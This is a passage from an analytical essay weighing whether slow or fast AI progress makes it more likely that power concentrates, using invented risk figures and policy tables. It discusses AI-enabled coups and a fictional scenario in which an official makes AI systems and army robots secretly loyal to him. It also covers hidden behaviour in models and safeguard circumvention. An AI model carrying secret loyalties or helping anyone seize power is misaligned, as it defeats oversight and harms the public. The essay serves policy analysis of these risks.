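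None of these answers directly compares fast and slow progress, and the 5% could result from either of two problems. If institutions fall behind because AI moves too quickly for them, slowing it down should help. But if they fall behind because AI companies influence the people who write the rules, extra years might just give the companies more time to do so.

### Signs from 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Brandt and Segal treat this as a sign that power is already moving from states to companies. It may be, but governments have to talk to companies to regulate them, and attendance doesn't show who influenced whom. A better sign of capture would be a rule that the companies opposed and governments then dropped without a good public reason.

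In a March 2026 survey that Brandt and Segal cite, 74% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. This supports Davidson's view that people can see a gradual problem while it is happening. It also shows that a large majority can see a problem and want more regulation without getting it.

Democracies have been struggling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Nord and colleagues report that 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. In 2005, the figures were 12 and 27. They found that a rapid concentration of power in the US presidency had reduced the country's score for liberal democracy by 24% in one year. Its score for limits imposed by the legislature fell by a third. When the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs, he imposed a new one under a different law.

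American elections had remained sound by the same measure, though V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. V-Dem quoted Lindberg as calling the 2026 midterms a critical test. The opposition won them in November, so voters could still take power from the president's party. V-Dem has not yet scored that election, and it will take longer to see whether the new Congress can restore the limits the old one lost.

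Political decline can be fast, even in an established democracy. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States lost about half as much on V-Dem's index as Hungary had lost since 2009. Sudden political changes during a gradual AI takeoff could therefore leave institutions too weak to manage the rest of it.

### Reform and resilience

Slowing AI down is only one way to help institutions keep up, and some researchers think it gets too much attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise people who ignore these limits, including some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. They also criticise people who want to keep existing institutions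 exactly as they are.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can give society valuable time, but they want people to use it for reform. They also call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience here means a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm it fails to prevent. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely only on making AI systems safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

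Applied to concentrated power, this is an argument that c and r depend on more than the speed of AI. In a fast or slow takeoff, a country could keep paper records and trained staff so that a ministry could switch off its AI, or let courts inspect the systems that officials use. But reforms need time to work. Suppose a country starts with c at 4% and r at 6%, and reforms raise r to 16%. If they work immediately, the ten-year risk falls from 25% to 17%. If they take five years to have any effect, it falls only to 23%. This is a reason to disagree with Davidson's suggestion that most of the work can wait.

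Societies can recover from a cyberattack or a recession, but not from irreversible capture. Resilience therefore has to work before capture becomes irreversible, and that point may be hard to recognise until it has passed.

AI adoption may not be equally slow for those trying to capture power and those resisting them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI spreads decades after its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals are cautious because they are held accountable for harming patients. A government that buys surveillance tools may not be accountable to the people it wrongly arrests, so it has less reason to wait. If the tools of capture spread faster than the tools for oversight, adoption that is slow on average could still favor capture.

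### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers would need to estimate c and r separately, and see how both change with the pace of AI. They could compare governments that automated to the same extent over different lengths of time. Suppose twenty countries each automated half of their civil service, ten in three years and ten in fifteen. If the slower ones kept stronger courts, freer media and more ability to reverse decisions, extra time would seem to favour resistance. If the slower ones became more dependent on a few suppliers and changed course less often, it would seem to favour capture. Researchers would also have to allow for the possibility that well-governed countries choose to automate slowly.

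Attempts to reverse automation would be especially informative. Researchers could record how often a ministry, court or police force replaced its AI supplier or went back to human staff, how long this took and what it cost. If these changes became slower and more expensive with each year of use, r would be falling even if no one had yet abused the system. If they were still easy after ten years, there would be much less reason to worry about dependence.

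Beraja and colleagues measured AI's effect on local unrest, but it matters more whether AI prevents democratic recoveries like those in Sri Lanka and Mauritius. Researchers could also use existing data on recoveries to test this, by comparing declining democracies that had bought AI surveillance with similar ones that hadn't. There have been only a few dozen episodes since 1994, and few are recent enough to involve modern AI, so a clear answer might take another decade.

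A better survey would be much quicker. CFR could ask the same experts how well courts and regulators would have kept up by the time AI could first do nearly all office work, if that happened in 2030 and if it happened in 2045. If they expected institutions to be no stronger in 2045, they would be saying that fifteen more years wouldn't help. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would directly address whether slower progress helps institutions keep up.

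## Whether policies lower total risk or move it between routes

Governments will probably have to choose policies before anyone knows whether slower AI progress does more to help people resist a concentration of power or to help a small group capture it. The speed of progress matters for that choice even if the total risk is the same at any speed, because a policy that prevents a sudden seizure of power may do nothing about a gradual one.

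### What knowing the speed would be worth

Suppose that in the invented case, where the total risk is 22% in both fast and slow takeoffs, a government can adopt only one of two measures. An emergency plan would give courts and the legislature their own access to the strongest AI within days of a breakthrough. It would cut the risk of seizure from 20% to 10% in a fast takeoff but do nothing in a slow one. A share scheme would give every citizen a growing stake in AI companies over fifteen years. It would cut the risk of gradual concentration from 18% to 8% in a slow takeoff, but a fast takeoff would be over before the shares were worth much.

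Each measure therefore lowers the total to 12% at one speed and leaves it at 22% at the other.

value of knowing the speed = risk after the best choice without knowing − risk after the best choice for each speed

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk with emergency plan | Risk with share scheme | Risk if the government knows the speed | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 13% | 12% | 1 point |
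| 50% | 17% | 17% | 12% | 5 points |
| 90% | 13% | 21% | 12% | 1 point |

If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, knowing which is coming would add as much risk reduction as either measure achieves on average. A forecast that was right 80% of the time would still add 3 points. But if the government already gave a fast takeoff a 90% chance, the same forecast would add nothing, because the emergency plan would be the better choice whatever it predicted. Even after a forecast of a slow takeoff, the chance of one would be only 31%.

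Knowing the speed also doesn't help a government that can adopt both measures from the start. Uncertainty about the speed makes measures that work at any speed more attractive. For example, if a third measure reduced the risk by 6 points in every case, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of a fast takeoff was between 40% and 60%.

The order of the measures matters too. Davidson and colleagues say that protections against coups must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with one. A government that waited to see how fast takeoff was would be too late if it was fast, but might still have years to act if it was slow. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and a late start halves the benefit of the share scheme. Preparing the emergency plan first and adding the share scheme only if takeoff proves slow would then lower the risk to 14.5%, compared with 17% for either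 measure alone. This supports Davidson's view that work on preventing coups is more urgent, unless citizens would by then have lost the leverage they needed to get the shares.

### Slowing development and slowing use

Slowing AI should make it harder to seize power if every project slows, because a lead of the same number of months then gives a smaller advantage. Slowing only the followers should make it easier. If the leader and the followers were each gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and restrictions on chip sales cut the followers' gain to 7, the gap would grow by 7 points a year even though AI progress worldwide had slowed.

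Enforcing a slowdown also creates a new source of power. Inspectors would need the authority to enter data centers and stop training runs, and whoever controlled the inspectors could let a favored project continue in secret. International cooperation, which Katzke and Futerman prefer, would partly address this problem because rival governments would have reason to watch each other's inspectors. A slowdown's effect on the gradual route is harder to predict, since it depends on who makes better use of the extra time.

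A government could slow the use of AI in its army and ministries without slowing AI development. That would keep people in jobs where they could refuse orders, which should lower both the risk that power concentrates gradually and the risk that a president stages a coup with a loyal robot army. It would do little to stop a company with a decisive lead in AI from seizing power, and might help the company, because officials without good AI would find it harder to notice what it was doing. As a compromise, the government could give AI to auditors and regulators before giving it to armed units.

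### Oversight that moves power between actors

In the profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar warns that oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to grab power. Oversight could therefore shift risk from executives to officials even if takeoff speed stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company executives have an 8% chance of taking control and officials have a 4% chance. If strict oversight cuts the executives' chance to 3% but raises the officials' to 7%, the total falls from 12% to 10%. The added risk from officials cancels three-fifths of the reduction in risk from executives.

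How much oversight of AI companies lowers the total risk depends on who oversees them. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that a president's appointees aren't the only people able to question a company. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Because these measures limit both officials and companies, they are less likely to move the risk from one to the other.

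Merging the leading projects under government control is much riskier. A single project is easier to guard against spies and can pool scarce chips, and merging could also ease the competition that can lead companies to neglect safety. But Davidson and colleagues think the merged project could gain a lead of many years, and they advise governments to avoid merging projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

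Centralisation might not leave elected officials in charge. In a fictional scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the US government puts all leading AI development under one director, who replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that the head of a government project could be as dangerous as the head of a company.

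Hadshar adds that efforts to prevent power grabs can backfire at any speed of AI progress. Publicity about how a small group could take over might give someone the idea, or lead rivals to move first because they think everyone else is about to. She suggests focusing on measures that would be hard to misuse, such as audits, rather than on detailed descriptions of how a coup might work.

### Restricted access and the Mythos models

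Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public was a real-world test of restricted access. The model found software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic began adding about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

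The case has mixed implications for coup risk. Mythos made it more believable that a small group could hack an army's autonomous weapons, as Davidson and colleagues fear, while Glasswing made such hacking harder by having defenders repair software first. But a single company decided who could protect themselves, and it kept the model for its own use throughout. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems with several independent groups so that no small group has them alone. 80,000 Hours suggests including Congress and auditors when a system is too dangerous for general release. Software companies can repair flaws, but they can't restrain an AI company the way a legislature can.

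None of this put anyone close to seizing a country, because breaking into computers is only one part of a coup and most armies still consist of human soldiers.

Control over access then passed to the government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the model with added safeguards, on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone that evening because it saw no other way to comply immediately.

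The government was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon had told the White House about one way to do so. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

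Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem. Even so, the episode shows how quickly officials could take over a decision that had belonged to a company. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the order followed a public clash between the government and Anthropic over military uses of Claude. It worries that a government could use safety rules to discipline companies that displease it, though the timing alone doesn't prove that this happened here. Leicht suggests another motive officials may have for wanting early control of such models. Intelligence agencies may be keeping software flaws secret for their own use, and would want to know which ones a model is about to expose.

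The Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but objects to making restriction the normal response. It thinks that would concentrate economic and political power in a few companies and agencies while defenses stayed weak. As an example of misplaced priorities, it cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) also takes the dangers of misuse seriously but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work with the most advanced AI.

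Restricting access probably does more harm in a fast takeoff, because the same delay leaves the public much further behind when AI improves quickly. But a fast takeoff is also when defenders would most need a head start.

Anthropic has since widened access to its most capable models. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access under a program announced in October on the *Project Glasswing* (2026) page, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Letting an independent body hear appeals would reduce the company's control without releasing the models to everyone.

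### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because nobody can take the weights back once a developer has published them. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of its twelve recommendations, including barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. The chairs did not propose banning the models everywhere.

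Their main security argument is about dependence. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), they compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. AI models would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from. A model could also carry biases or hidden behavior from its training into each of those products.

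The chairs also warn about attacks, citing public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts would do more to reduce dependence on them than to prevent hacking, because criminals could still download them.

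Users of Chinese open-weight models raised the concern about concentration. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups urged the president in July not to ban the models, saying a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. The startups stood to gain from cheap models, and the ban they opposed was broader than what the committee chairs later proposed. Still, the two sides partly agree, since the committees also examined whether American companies would have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* announcement (2026).

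On the gradual route, the restriction would replace some dependence on Chinese developers with dependence on a few American ones. That might be worthwhile for power station operators worried about sabotage, but it would not make control of AI less concentrated. A strong American open-weight model would reduce both kinds of dependence. But until American open models catch up with Chinese ones, organisations that switched would be about twice as far behind the leaders as they are now.

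The effect on a seizure of power would probably be small, since Chinese developers would stay as close to the leading American developers as before. But relying on the Chinese developers to keep power spread out would also be risky. The chairs say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

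### Audits, lawful AI and wider ownership

Transparency and audits should help prevent sudden coups whether AI progress is fast or slow, as long as they start early. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to let auditors search models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They add that a company's internal security has to stop its own senior executives from tampering with a model, because a chief executive is one of the people most able to do it.

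Audits are weaker in a fast takeoff, when the company's AI may be far better than the auditors' AI. In a slow takeoff, audits could reveal, for example, that every model advising a ministry favors the same tax policy, but knowing this would not give citizens any leverage to change it.

AI trained to obey the law could restore one of the protections that soldiers provide today. If an army's robots refused illegal orders, a president could not use them to shut down a court. Davidson and colleagues also want AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or to help anyone get around security. But much of the gradual route is legal. A company can legally replace its workers, grow rich and lobby for lower taxes, and law-abiding AI would help it do so. A ruling party that controlled the legislature could also change the law first, and the robots would then enforce the new version. Training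 AI to follow the law may therefore encourage people who want power to seek it by legal means.

Wider ownership could keep citizens influential through shares and dividends after their wages disappeared, but it would hardly slow down someone with a decisive lead, who could confiscate those assets. Spreading computing power could do more, because rivals need it to keep up. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries can run advanced AI. But if an American company still owned the chips and models, the host country would gain only the ability to switch them off. Data centres also take years to build, so they would do little in a fast takeoff that began before they were ready.

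The table compares these effects. "Argued" means a source argues that the effect occurs, and "inferred" means only the reasoning above supports it.

| Policy | Seizure using a decisive lead | Coup without a decisive lead | Gradual route | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow every AI project | Lower (argued) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Katzke and Futerman |
| Slow AI's use in government | Possibly higher (inferred) | Lower (inferred) | Lower (inferred) | – |
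| Oversee AI companies | Lower for executives, higher for officials (argued) | Lower for executives, higher for officials (argued) | Lower if overseers stay independent (inferred) | 80,000 Hours |
| Merge AI projects | Higher (argued) | Higher (argued) | Higher (inferred) | Davidson and colleagues |
| Restrict access to the strongest models | Higher for insiders (argued) | Lower while defenders fix software (inferred) | Higher (argued) | Davidson and colleagues; Stimson Center |
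| Share strong models with independent bodies | Lower (argued) | Lower (argued) | Slightly lower (inferred) | Davidson and colleagues; 80,000 Hours |
| Limit Chinese open-weight models | Little change (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Less dependence on China (argued), more on a few American companies (argued) | House Homeland Security Committee; startups quoted by Constantin |
| Require transparency and audits | Lower (argued) | Lower (argued) | Slightly lower (inferred) | Davidson and colleagues |
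| Train AI to follow the law | Lower (argued) | Lower (argued) | Little change (inferred) | Davidson and colleagues |
| Spread ownership of capital | Little change (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Lower (argued) | Trammell and Ho |
| Spread computing power | Lower (argued) | Little change (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | 80,000 Hours |

Audits and shared access come closest to lowering every kind of risk, though they do little to lower the risk from the gradual route. Wider ownership of capital would lower that risk more than any measure aimed at coups would.

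All these policies also work only if the people they restrain don't remove them. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. They think some would be harder to remove, such as terms of service that developers enforce through the technology itself, because no one person could cancel them. In a slow takeoff, the policies have to last longer. If a law had a 2% chance of repeal each year, it would have a 96% chance of lasting through a two-year takeoff but only a 55% chance of lasting through a thirty-year one.
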